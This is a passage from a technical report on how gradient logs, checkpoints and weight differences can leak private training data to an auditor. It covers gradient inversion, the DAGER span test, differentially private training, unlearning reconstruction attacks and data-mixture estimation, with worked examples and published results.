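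Here $c_t(z)$ is the size-limited gradient that $z$ would produce at the weights of step $t$. The first term rewards a gradient that points the same way as the remainder, and the second penalises differences between individual entries.

At large values of $\varepsilon$, the gradient attack's average squared pixel error was lower by orders of magnitude. The gradient attack began to work well at an $\varepsilon$ between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. The attack on the final weights can reconstruct images from models trained without noise, but failed at every reasonable privacy setting.

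The gradient attack did better with less information about what the target might look like. It used only the image's size, label and range of pixel values, while the attack on final weights trained on 40,000 similar images. The experiment compared only these two attacks, and a better attack on final weights may exist.

### An attacker who knows all the other data

Both attackers knew every training image except the target, but the gradient attacker could use this knowledge more directly. In a batch of 1,000, subtracting the 999 known gradients leaves only the target's gradient. The result therefore measures how well a log exposes one record when all the others are known, and doesn't show that an auditor could recover a whole training set from the log.

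Hayes and colleagues tested how much subtraction matters using a simpler attack, in which the attacker has a shortlist of possible images. The attacker computes each candidate's gradient and picks the one that best aligns with the logged gradients. Without subtraction, the attack did only slightly worse when the training set contained four other images, but it did no better than guessing when there were 128 others.

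A batch of 129 may still be vulnerable despite that failure. The shortlist attack relies on the target's gradient standing out from the total, but the span test on text can separate many examples at once.

An auditor could partly satisfy the strong assumption. If a developer fine-tunes a model on a mixture of public data and a few private records, an auditor who knows which public examples were in each batch can subtract their gradients and attack what remains. The number of private examples in the batch then matters more than the batch's total size.

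Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, tested gradient inversion using a small VGG-11 network and CheXpert, a public set of 224,000 chest X-rays. Their attacker received the gradient of a single X-ray and ran gradient matching for 100,000 iterations, which produced an image that looked almost identical to the original. When the gradient came from differentially private training, the same attack produced only noise.

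Berrada and colleagues tested the attack under conditions that strongly favoured the attacker. They attacked the first training step because image gradients are easier to invert early in training. An auditor would need a log of single-example gradients, or enough knowledge to subtract the other examples' contributions from the batch gradient, and the attack would work best on entries from early in training.

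### Using the history to test privacy

Privacy researchers distinguish between an auditor who sees the model throughout training and one who sees only the final weights. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) call the first setting "full state" and the second "hidden state". They note that a developer can often enforce the hidden-state setting by computing all gradients in-house and not publishing checkpoints.

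An auditor here is someone who tests how well a training method protects privacy, usually by planting a record in the training data and trying to detect it afterwards. This is membership inference rather than reconstruction, but the training history is useful for it too. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) found in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that when the auditor sees every update, the measured leakage nearly matches the theoretical maximum. Their method needs only two training runs.

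Testing for leakage takes much more compute without the training history. Berrada and colleagues checked their own software using the losses of finished models, and trained a million small models for each setting. At a theoretical $\varepsilon$ of 8, they measured an $\varepsilon$ of at least 2.2 with 60,000 training images and at least 4.3 with 100. However, Modi and colleagues cite tests of final models that found leakage close to the theoretical maximum, so hiding the history doesn't guarantee low leakage.

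An auditor who wants to verify a privacy claim has a good reason to ask for per-step gradients. If the auditor wants to check whether the training software works correctly, the developer can run it on public data with a planted record and release the gradients from that run. The auditor can then look for errors without receiving gradients from the private run.

### Batch size in pretraining

Language-model pretraining averages each gradient over far more data than any of these experiments did. The span test requires the number of tokens in the batch to be smaller than the layer's width. *DAGER* says this condition almost always holds in practice, which is reasonable for a federated client with a few short texts but wrong for pretraining.

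The table divides the batch sizes in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* and *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* by the width of LLaMA-2 7B (4,096) and by a hypothetical width four times as large. The span test can work only if the result is below 1.

| Tokens per batch | Divided by 4,096 | Divided by 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 977 | 244 |
| 50 million | 12,207 | 3,052 |
| 75 million | 18,311 | 4,578 |

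Even the smallest of these batches is hundreds of times larger than the limit, so the test normally could not reject any guess.

Repeated tokens relax the limit slightly. In models such as LLaMA, a token's vector at the first attention layer doesn't depend on its position, so repeated tokens count only once there. An auditor could therefore learn which tokens were in a batch of 10,000 with 3,000 distinct ones, but not their order. This makes little difference in pretraining, because a varied batch of 4 million tokens would probably contain far more than 4,096 distinct ones.

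Pretraining gradients may still reveal training text even though the span test fails on them. LLaMA-2 7B has about 1,700 weights for every token in a batch of 4 million, so the gradient contains more than enough numbers to encode the text in principle. Li and Li recovered some text from gradients averaged over 128 film reviews, but such a batch has at most 65,536 tokens, about a sixtieth of the smallest batch in the table. A long log of gradients may not help much, because a pretraining text may contribute to only one or a few of them, whereas the target image in Hayes and colleagues' experiment contributed to all 100.

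### Where batches are smaller

Other parts of a large developer's training can fall within the span test's limit. The examples below are deductions from the algebra in *DAGER* and use illustrative batch sizes.

A fine-tuning batch of 16 examples with 200 tokens each has 3,200 tokens, which is below 4,096. Fine-tuning data may also be more sensitive than pretraining data, for example if it consists of customer conversations or medical notes.

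The limit is much lower if the developer uses LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. *DAGER* reports that its attack can also work with LoRA, but the gradient of the thin matrix that receives the token vectors has only as many columns as the matrix's rank. With a rank of 16, those columns span at most 16 dimensions, so the exact test can handle at most 16 distinct token vectors.

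In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Many methods multiply an answer's gradient by the difference between its reward and the average reward for that prompt. If all the answers get the same reward, that difference is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient, so the effective batch can be much smaller than the nominal one.

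The prompt's tokens also count only once, because their vectors are the same for every answer. A prompt of 90 tokens with eight answers of 500 tokens each has 4,090 distinct vectors, just below the limit. Longer answers or more prompts would exceed it. Much of the recovered text would be model output, but the prompts might come from real users.

**Workers and micro-batches.** Large training runs divide each batch among many processors, called workers. Each worker computes a gradient on its share, often in smaller pieces called micro-batches, and the software then averages the results. If a log records gradients before this averaging, each gradient comes from a much smaller batch.

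If 1,000 workers share a batch of 4 million tokens, each handles 4,000, which is below the limit of 4,096. That leaves only 96 dimensions to spare, so rounding errors might still make the test fail, but smaller micro-batches would leave more room. A single document of 8,000 tokens would exceed the limit.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts. An expert's gradient sums contributions from only the tokens routed to it. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts and the load is even, each expert receives 1/32 of the batch. For a batch of 4 million tokens, that is 125,000 tokens, still about 30 times the width of LLaMA-2 7B. For one worker's share of 4,000 tokens, it is only 125 tokens.

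Experts are harder to attack than one would expect from these numbers, for two reasons. The batch must be smaller than both dimensions of the weight matrix, so a narrow expert can be attacked only with smaller batches. The attention layers also mix all the tokens, so the attacker may be unable to use those layers to narrow down the vocabulary first. An expert that handles unusual text could still expose that text, because few other tokens would contribute to the expert's gradient.

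A developer who shares gradients should give the auditor the average over the full batch, not the values from each worker or micro-batch, because the auditor can't undo the averaging without knowing most of the other contributions.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on which attack the auditor uses. A training method $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible results,

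$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

In other words, adding or removing one example changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. The standard method, DP-SGD, achieves this by replacing the per-batch gradient with

$$\tilde g_t = \frac{1}{B}\left( \sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla_i \cdot \min\!\Big(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \nabla_i \rVert}\Big) + \sigma C\, \xi_t \right)$$

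Here $\nabla_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, and $\xi_t$ is a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. The software first clips each gradient, shrinking it if its length exceeds $C$, to limit each example's effect. It then adds noise in proportion to $C$.

In the two-weight model, the gradient $(6, 2)$ has a length of about 6.3. With $C = 1$, clipping shrinks it to about $(0.95, 0.32)$, which still points in the direction of the input $(3, 1)$. Adding noise of $(-0.8, 0.9)$ gives $(0.15, 1.22)$, which points in a different direction. Without the noise, clipping would not stop the span test, because shrinking an example's gradient doesn't change the space that its token vectors span.

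The standard proof for DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees every noisy gradient, so a developer can release all of them, and every intermediate model, without weakening the stated guarantee. This makes DP-SGD particularly suitable for an audit of the training history.

#### How strong the guarantee is

At an $\varepsilon$ of 8, the guarantee gives almost no protection against an attacker who only needs to decide whether a particular record was in the data, but it is more useful against reconstruction. Berrada and colleagues calculate that an attacker choosing among more than 18 equally likely candidates for a record can pick the right one at most half the time.

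The same $\varepsilon$ can also allow different amounts of leakage. Hayes and colleagues considered an attacker choosing among ten candidates, who would be right 10% of the time by chance. With $\varepsilon$ fixed at 4 and 100 training steps, the attacker's maximum success rate was about 20% when each step used 1% of the data and about 35% when each step used 99%. Their actual attack came close to these limits, succeeding about 15% and 32% of the time. An auditor's agreement should therefore state the batch size, noise level and number of steps as well as $\varepsilon$.

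DP-SGD's guarantee normally applies to one training example rather than to one person, so protection is weaker for someone with hundreds of messages in the data and for a secret that appears in many documents. DP-SGD also doesn't protect the pretraining data if the developer uses it only for fine-tuning.

A log of each worker's gradients can also break the guarantee. In Berrada and colleagues' software, every worker adds the same random noise before the software averages the results. This is correct for the average, but anyone with two workers' noisy gradients can subtract one from the other and cancel the noise. The span test could then work on the difference, because it allows examples to contribute with either positive or negative signs. The developer should release only the final noisy average.

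#### The cost of noise

When a developer fine-tunes a good pretrained image model, the loss of accuracy can be small. The table shows Berrada and colleagues' results, measured by AUROC for the two chest X-ray datasets and by the percentage of correct answers for the other two.

| Dataset | Without privacy | $\varepsilon = 8$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 89.97% | 89.24% | 86.34% |
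| MIMIC-CXR | 81.14% | 79.53% | 76.40% |
| ImageNet | 89.9% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Places-365 | 60.8% | 58.2% | – |

Training from scratch is harder. Modi and colleagues cite a best accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10 at an $\varepsilon$ of about 1, compared with more than 99% without differential privacy.

DP-SGD also needs more computation than ordinary training. On CheXpert, Berrada and colleagues' software processed examples about 6.5 times more slowly, mainly because DP-SGD must compute a separate gradient for each example, and it also needed more passes through the data. These experiments all used image classifiers, so they don't establish how much computation it would add when training a large language model.

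Earlier studies found that private training could widen accuracy gaps between demographic groups. Berrada and colleagues found no such systematic effect in their chest X-ray models, but they recommend checking for it in each application. An auditor who tests for discrimination should also check for this effect.

A developer who trained without DP-SGD can't protect an existing log by clipping it, because the log contains only each batch's average gradient. With the saved weights and the original data, the developer could recompute the gradients for selected steps, clip each example's contribution and add noise before releasing the result. The differential privacy guarantee would then limit what the released gradients reveal beyond what the weights already do.

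### Gradient norms and other summaries

An auditor can answer many questions about a training run without full gradients. Developers often record the gradient norm, the length of the per-batch gradient, because a sudden jump can signal that training has become unstable. The norm is one number per step. For a million steps, the norms would take up about 4 megabytes, while the training text at 4 million tokens per step would total 4 trillion tokens, so the norms can encode at most a tiny part of the text.

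A norm can still identify a record if the auditor knows nearly everything else. Suppose a batch contains two examples. The auditor knows the first, whose gradient is $(6, 2)$, and has two candidates for the second, with gradients $(-2, -4)$ and $(2, 2)$. The average gradient would have a norm of 2.24 with the first candidate and 4.47 with the second, so the auditor can tell from the logged norm which is correct. With a large batch, the difference would be much smaller, and rounding the norms would often hide it.

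Norms for individual examples are more sensitive. Modi and colleagues discarded the training examples with the largest gradient entries, on the theory that these have an unusual influence on the model. In one MNIST test at a theoretical $\varepsilon$ of 10, this reduced the measured leakage about a planted record from 3.03 to 0, which suggests that gradient size helps identify records that stand out. An auditor could therefore use a list of these norms to find unusual patients or mislabelled records. Gradient size can also help reveal membership and private labels.

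The privacy guarantee doesn't extend to such a list. Modi and colleagues' proof covers a model trained with their filter but assumes the scores stay inside the training software. A developer who publishes the scores without noise releases additional information about every record.

Averages over groups of records are safer, provided that the groups are large and the auditor can't request many overlapping ones. If two groups differ by one record, the auditor can work out that record's norm by subtraction. Rounded per-batch norms should be enough for most questions about whether a run was stable or matched the developer's description, and they carry far less risk than the gradients.

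## Checkpoints: one, two or a series

Most developers discard their gradients but keep checkpoints, and the difference between two checkpoints is built from the gradients of the steps in between. If the checkpoints are one plain training step apart, an auditor can calculate the per-batch gradient exactly. The more steps there are between them, the less the difference resembles the gradient of any one batch. An auditor with a single checkpoint can't compute a difference, although in some small classifiers the weights themselves are a weighted sum of gradients on training examples.

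### One step apart

Rearranging the update rule for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) gives

$$g_t = \frac{w_t - w_{t+1}}{\eta}$$

If a weight moves from 1.000 to 0.995 at a learning rate of 0.01, its entry in the per-batch gradient is 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5. In the two-weight model, the step from $(2, -1)$ to $(1.7, -1.1)$ at a rate of 0.05 gives the gradient $(6, 2)$. An auditor with both checkpoints can therefore do anything for that step that one with a gradient log could do, and the same limits on batch size apply.

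Keeping the learning rate secret offers little protection. An attacker who wrongly assumed a rate of 0.02 would halve every gradient entry, getting 0.25 instead of 0.5, but the exact attacks don't depend on the gradient's overall size. For the neuron with input $(2, -1, 3)$ and an error of 0.5, the weights change by $-\eta\,(1, -0.5, 1.5)$ and the bias by $-0.5\eta$, so dividing the weight changes by the bias change returns the input for any $\eta$. The span test on text also gives the same answer if the whole gradient is doubled.

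Rounding is a bigger obstacle. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the nearest available number to 0.995 is about 0.9961, so the attacker would calculate 0.39 instead of 0.5. A weight that started at 1.000 and fell by less than about 0.002 would appear unchanged. Rounding a gradient does less damage because the error is proportional to the gradient, not to the much larger weight. The full-precision copy of the weights in a complete training checkpoint avoids most of this problem, but a checkpoint meant only for running the model may not include one.

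The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. With Adam, the change in a weight is not proportional to its current gradient, so the auditor would also need the optimizer state.

### Several steps apart

Developers rarely save a checkpoint after every step, so most weight differences combine many gradients. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *NL-SME*, write the difference after $T$ plain steps as an average:

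$$\frac{w_0 - w_T}{\eta\, T} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t$$

Each $g_t$ comes from different weights and usually from a different batch. The attacker knows the average but not the weights in between.

Suppose a second step in the two-weight model uses a new example, with input $(1, 2)$ and label 1. At the weights $(1.7, -1.1)$ its gradient is $(-1.5, -3)$, and the step takes the model to $(1.775, -0.95)$. From the starting and final weights, the attacker can calculate the sum of the two gradients, $(4.5, -1)$. But an attacker who guessed both examples correctly and computed their gradients at the starting weights would get $(5, 0)$. The correct guess would therefore not match the observed sum exactly, and an incorrect guess might match it better.

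A learning rate that changes during training adds to the error. If the second step had used half the rate, the attacker's estimate of the sum would have been $(5.25, 0.5)$, which points in a different direction from $(4.5, -1)$. An auditor who has the learning-rate schedule from a complete training checkpoint can allow for this.

The simplest response is to ignore the fact that the weights change between steps and treat the whole difference as one gradient from one large batch. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *AGIC*, found that this worked well at a learning rate of 0.0001, when the weights hardly move. They advise against it at 0.01. The alternative at the time was to simulate the client's training on guessed images and adjust them until the simulation ended at the right weights. This is slow because the attacker has to repeat every training step each time the guess changes. With eight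 steps, treating the difference as one gradient was five times faster.

Later attacks look for substitute weights at which a single gradient would come closest to the average. SME searches along the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. Xia and colleagues let the search leave that line, with a penalty for moving far from it, and average the gradients at two nearby points instead of using one. They tested the methods on 50 CIFAR-100 photographs, with batches of 10 and a learning rate of 0.004.

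The table gives their results as PSNR, a measure of image quality in decibels. A PSNR of 20 decibels corresponds to an average squared pixel error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and every extra 10 decibels divides that error by ten.

| Method | Where it computes gradients | 100 steps | 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | The starting weights | 14.9 | 12.0 |
| SME | A point on the line between the checkpoints | 21.5 | 18.2 |
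| NL-SME | Two points on or near that line | 26.1 | 23.9 |

A PSNR of 23.9 means an error of about 0.004, well below the 0.03 that Zhu and colleagues reported in 2019 for attacks on a single gradient. Taking 250 steps before reporting therefore did not protect these images. Reconstruction was best at 25 steps and worse at 5, so a few extra steps did not always help the client. Mixing the client's update with those of four others, in proportions of 75% to 25%, lowered the PSNR only to 25.1.

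Common defences had mixed results. On handwritten characters, discarding 90% of the entries in every gradient cut the PSNR from 24.2 to 23.0. Clipping each example's gradient and adding a little noise also made almost no difference, but the strongest noise reduced the PSNR to 15.6. Xia and colleagues did not calculate a differential privacy guarantee for any of these noise levels or measure the effect on the model's accuracy.

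The main tests made the attack easier by using small convolutional networks with random weights and by giving the attacker every label, the number of images, the batch size and the learning rate. All the attacks did worse on networks that had already trained for some time. After 20 rounds of federated training, simulation beat NL-SME on two of the four measures of image quality.

Repetition probably matters even more for an audit. The 100 steps were 20 passes over the same 50 images, so each image contributed to 20 of the gradients in the average. In language-model pretraining, 100 steps of 4 million tokens each would cover 400 million tokens, most of which the model might see only once. The results are more relevant to a developer who fine-tunes a model with many passes over a small private dataset than to one who pretrains a model.

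For text, the algebra in *DAGER* suggests a stricter limit. The weight difference is a sum of gradients, so the span test's token limit applies to all the batches between the checkpoints combined. With 400 tokens per batch and a width of 4,096, the test would reach its limit after 10 steps, unless the batches repeated the same text. The token vectors also shift slightly as the weights change, so an attacker would need a method that tolerates small errors, such as the search in *TIGER*.

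### A series of checkpoints

Each extra checkpoint splits an interval into shorter ones. In the two-step example, an auditor who also had the middle checkpoint, $(1.7, -1.1)$, could calculate the gradients $(6, 2)$ and $(-1.5, -3)$ separately and attack each one.

Like a gradient log, a series is more useful if the developer trains on the same data more than once. Xu, Hong and colleagues describe how a federated-learning server could combine updates from several passes, even if the client shuffles its data each time:

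1. Reconstruct a rough set of images from each update separately.
2. Compare the images from different passes and pair the most similar ones, which probably came from the same original.
3. Search again for a single image that fits both updates in a pair.

The same procedure would work on checkpoints saved during each pass over a fine-tuning set, as long as the differences between them were good enough for a rough first reconstruction.

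With a series of checkpoints, an auditor can also estimate when the developer trained on a document that the auditor already has. If the model's loss on the document falls sharply between two checkpoints and hardly changes between the others, the developer probably trained on it in that interval. This is membership inference, and the auditor only needs to be able to run each version of the model.

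### Before and after a deletion

A different kind of checkpoint pair arises when someone asks a company to remove their data from a model. The company can retrain the model without that person's record, and an auditor checking the result might ask for the models from before and after. The two models share almost all their training data, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of the shared data's influence and isolates that of the deleted record.

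For example, a straight line can be fitted to three training points, $(0, 2)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 6)$, each from a different person. The line that minimises the squared error has an intercept of 1 and a slope of 2, so the weights are $w_+ = (1, 2)$. If the third person asks for deletion, refitting the line to the other two points gives $w_- = (2, -1)$.

The original line was the best fit, so the gradients of the three points added up to zero there. With half the squared error as the loss, they were $(-1, 0)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$. Removing the third leaves a total of $(1, 2)$, which is exactly the opposite of the missing gradient, and retraining moves the weights until the total is zero again. The distance they move depends on the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. The attacker can therefore multiply the change in weights by the curvature to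 recover the gradient of the deleted example:

$$\nabla_w\, \ell(f(x; w_+), y) \;\approx\; K\,(w_- - w_+)$$

Here $K$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss on the remaining data. For the two remaining points, it is $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$. Multiplying $K$ by the change in weights, $(1, -3)$, gives $(-1, -2)$, the deleted point's gradient. The first entry belongs to the intercept, which acts as a bias, so dividing the second entry by the first gives the deleted input, 2. The first entry is also the error, the prediction minus the label. The original line predicted 5, so the deleted label was 6.

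This calculation is exact for linear regression. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that it also works approximately for other models and losses. The attacker does not have the remaining training data, so it estimates the curvature from public data of the same kind. Dividing by the bias entry cancels any error in the overall scale of that estimate.

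On income data from the American Community Survey, the attack recovered deleted records from linear regression models almost perfectly. It was less accurate on classifiers that predicted whether a person's income was high or low, but still reconstructed many records closely. The attack also targeted image classifiers with up to about 40,000 weights, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its reconstructions resembled the deleted images more closely than did either an average public image or the public image whose predictions changed most after the deletion.

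These models were so simple that a single version revealed very little. When Bertran and colleagues ran a leading membership inference test on linear models of the income data, it did little better than guessing. Someone with both versions could therefore learn more about the person who asked for deletion than about the people who stayed in the data.

The attack can also recover the original image when the model applies a linear layer to fixed features. It first recovers the features, then searches for an image that produces them. Developers often fine-tune only the last layer of a large pretrained network, and the resulting model has this same structure. Bertran and colleagues tested the attack with random features rather than features from a large network.

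Deep networks are likely to be much harder to attack in this way. Their training rarely ends at an exact minimum, and retraining from a different random start can change the weights far more than removing one record does. The curvature matrix also has a row and a column for every weight, so the attacker would have to approximate it. If the developer handles many deletion requests together, the difference contains the sum of those people's gradients, which the attacker has to separate as with any other batch. An auditor who only needs to know whether the deletion process works could test it on a planted record instead of comparing two models that differ by a real person's data.

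### A base model and its fine-tuned version

Developers often publish a language model both before and after fine-tuning. The difference between the two checkpoints is the sum of all the updates made during fine-tuning, so it is usually a poor substitute for any one batch's gradient. It can still indicate what kind of text the developer used.

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, use the difference to find public text that would train a similar model. Their method, SELECT, has four steps:

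1. Collect a large set of public passages. For a classification task, use the fine-tuned model to label each one.
2. Compute the gradient of each passage in the last layer of the model, at several points on the line between the base and fine-tuned weights.
3. Measure how far a training step on each passage would move the model towards the fine-tuned weights.
4. Add passages one at a time, choosing each so that the combined training step points in the right direction.

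At the base weights $w_0$, the score for a passage $x$ is

$$s(x) = -\nabla_w\, \ell(x; w_0) \cdot (w_f - w_0)$$

where $w_f$ are the fine-tuned weights. The printed formula in the paper omits the minus sign, but a training step moves against the gradient, so a useful passage is one whose negative gradient points towards $w_f$.

In the two-weight model, suppose the base weights are $(2, -1)$ and the fine-tuned weights are $(1.7, -1.1)$. The true training example has gradient $(6, 2)$ and scores 2. The false candidate described earlier, with input $(6, 2)$ and label 9, has the same gradient and score. A high score therefore means that training on an example would have a similar effect on the model, not that the developer trained on it.

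Morris and colleagues tested SELECT on versions of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, fine-tuned to classify news, encyclopedia entries or film reviews. They used it to select 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, then trained a new classifier on them and measured its accuracy. The table compares this accuracy with that of classifiers trained on passages chosen at random, on the 1,000 passages that scored highest individually, and on the true training data.

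| Task | Random | Highest individual scores | SELECT | True data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 65.6% | 48.0% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, 14 categories | 40.2% | 20.5% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, positive or negative | 55.2% | 53.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

On AG News, the selected passages closed about two-thirds of the gap between random text and the true data. The true training sets had 10,000 examples, ten times as many as SELECT could choose, so the comparison somewhat understates how useful each selected passage was. Choosing the passages with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random, because the best matches tended to resemble one another.

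The result also depends on the public text, because an attacker can select only from the passages available. In another test on AG News, accuracy was 81.8% with passages from the same news collection, 79.2% with Wikipedia passages, and only 36.3% with film reviews. None of the Wikipedia text was in the private training set.

Tests on Llama-3.2, a family of language models, show this limit more clearly. SELECT found text that was much better for training than random passages but scarcely more like the private data. Morris and colleagues measured the benefit to training by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For the version with 3 billion weights, training on random passages gave a perplexity of 3.31, SELECT gave 2.30 and the true data gave 2.01. The distance from the true dataset, based on the meaning of the sentences, was 1.329 for SELECT and 1.331 for random passages.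 In a separate test of this distance, replacing all the selected text with genuine training examples reduced it to 0.685.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the distance barely changed because the public text already resembled the fine-tuning data. This may be part of the reason, but the selected text is still not a reconstruction. The method is more intrusive if the public collection contains the true training documents. The selected set came closer to the private one when a larger share of the true documents was in the collection, so an attacker might be able to locate some of them. The attacker would then learn that the developer had used those documents, but would already have their text.

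#### The mixture of training data

An auditor may want to know the proportions of different kinds of data in a fine-tuning set, for example to check a developer's claim that only a tenth of it was medical. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates these proportions from the base and fine-tuned weights.

The method blends the two sets of weights to create 15 artificial checkpoints between them. At each one, it takes labelled samples from every category of data and measures how strongly a training step on each sample would move the model towards the fine-tuned weights. It then averages these scores by category. If medical samples consistently score high, the developer probably used a lot of medical data. The attacker can turn the averages into proportions with a simple formula, or with a small network trained using models fine-tuned on known mixtures.

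Huang and colleagues tested this on BERT and the smallest GPT-2, using 40 mixtures of 5,000 examples from each of four text datasets. The categories were each dataset's classes, such as news topics. The table gives the average error in the estimated proportions, where 0.05 means 5 percentage points.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume equal proportions | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership test based on the loss | 0.063 | 0.141 |
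| WARP, simple formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

The trained network had the lowest average error for both models, but the membership test did better on two of the four datasets for BERT. Even the best result on GPT-2 was not very precise. With an error of 10 percentage points, an auditor could not test a claim about a tenth of the data, but might be able to tell that the developer had used mostly medical text.

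Real checkpoints from the training run did not improve the estimates. With the trained network, they gave average errors of 0.074 on BERT and 0.121 on GPT-2, both higher than with the artificial checkpoints. Huang and colleagues attribute this to noise in the real training path, because individual batches push the weights in different directions. An auditor who wants only the mixture may therefore have little reason to ask for a series of checkpoints.

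The method requires samples from the same source as the private data, already sorted into the right categories. Training the small network also requires many fine-tuning runs on known mixtures. The output is a list of proportions, which may be commercially sensitive but contains no individual records.

### One checkpoint

In some small classifiers, the final weights settle into a pattern that depends on the training examples in a known way.

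Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, studied networks that sort inputs into two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$. The sign of the output $f(x; w)$ gives the predicted class, and its size indicates how confident the prediction is. The usual loss for such a network never quite reaches zero, so training keeps making the weights larger even after the network has classified every example correctly. Under certain conditions, the direction of the weights approaches one that satisfies the stationarity equation

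$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_w f(x_i; w), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The weights are then a weighted sum of the gradients of the network's output on the training examples. For a single example, the gradient of the loss differs from the gradient of the output only by a numerical factor. The coefficient $\lambda_i$ is nonzero only for examples on the margin, which the network classifies with less confidence than the others, so the other examples contribute nothing to the sum.

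The attack resembles gradient matching, with the weights as the target. The attacker starts with random images and coefficients and adjusts both until the right-hand side is as close as possible to the known weights. The attacker needs only an upper limit on the number of training images. Haim and colleagues used twice as many guesses as there were real images and assigned each of the two labels to half of them. They also penalised pixel values outside the normal range.

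The networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each and were trained on 500 images, either handwritten digits from MNIST (classified as odd or even) or photographs from CIFAR-10 (classified as vehicles or animals). The attack recovered dozens of images from each network that closely resembled the originals, with some noise. The photograph classifier has about 4.1 million weights and its training set has about 1.5 million pixel values, so there are more equations than unknown pixels.

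Training ran for a million passes over the 500 images, far longer than usual. Starting with very small weights in the first layer also improved the reconstructions considerably. Recovery became harder with more training images, and the method did not readily extend to convolutional networks. But it still worked on a network with biases in every hidden layer, a case the theory does not cover.

#### False training sets

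Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a single solution. A linear classifier with two weights shows why. For such a model, the gradient of the output is just the input. Suppose the training examples are $(1, 1)$ with label $+1$ and $(1, -1)$ with label $-1$. The weights $(0, 1)$ satisfy the stationarity equation with both coefficients equal to one half:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -1) = (0, 1)$$

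But $(5, 1)$ and $(5, -1)$ satisfy it too, and they still would with any other number in place of 5. An attacker who knows that every entry lies between −1 and 1 can rule out 5 but not 0.3.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove that the same problem affects two-layer ReLU networks. An attacker can often merge two examples into one between them, or split one into two on opposite sides of it, and the equation still holds. If the training data leave some direction in the input space unused, as when certain pixels are black in every image, infinitely many false training sets satisfy the equation, some of them arbitrarily far from the real one. The attack cannot choose between them without prior knowledge of the data.

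To test this, Refael and colleagues trained a network on 500 artificial points, all at a distance of 1 from the origin. They then ran the attack from starting guesses at various distances. Every run fitted the equation about equally well, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting distance moved away from 1. In another test, they shifted every pixel value in the CIFAR photographs by a constant the attacker did not know. After a shift of 0.5, the attack recovered only vague features of a few images, and after a shift of 5 it failed completely.

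This result weakens the attack less for photographs than for other data. Anyone who attacks an image classifier knows the normal range of pixel values, and an auditor probably knows the data format too. Refael and colleagues suggest that a developer could apply a secret shift to the data before training, but acknowledge that an attacker might work out the shift from the model.

The two papers also appear to disagree about long training. Haim and colleagues got better images from networks that had trained for longer, while Refael and colleagues argue that such networks are harder to attack. Both can be right, because longer training makes the equation more accurate but also makes distant false solutions fit it more closely. It therefore helps attackers who can already exclude implausible images and hurts the rest.

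#### The choice of optimizer

The stationarity equation above describes gradient descent, and other optimizers lead to different equations. Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, adapted the attack to Adam and to Muon, a newer optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Their networks were the same size as Haim and colleagues' and were also trained on 500 images. The table shows the average similarity between the 30 best reconstructions and the real images, on a scale where 1 means identical and anything above 0.4 is recognisable.

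| Training set | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, odd or even | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, vehicles or animals | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Habani and colleagues explain the order by how tightly each equation constrains the sum of gradients. With SGD, the sum has to point in the same direction as the entire list of weights. With Muon, it has to match the strongest directions in each weight matrix, which is a looser but still specific constraint. In the idealised equation for Adam, the sum only has to be concentrated on the largest weights and have the right signs there, which allows many more false training sets to fit.

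Muon leaked more than SGD, even though its equation is less specific, because its weights approached the final pattern after about 10,000 iterations, compared with a million for SGD. When Habani and colleagues trained all the models to the same very low loss, SGD scored nearly as high as Muon in some cases. With 100 training images, Muon scored 0.70 and SGD 0.62, and on a network with three hidden layers they scored 0.423 and 0.417. With 500 images and the original network, Muon still scored much higher. Adam scored lowest in all of these tests.

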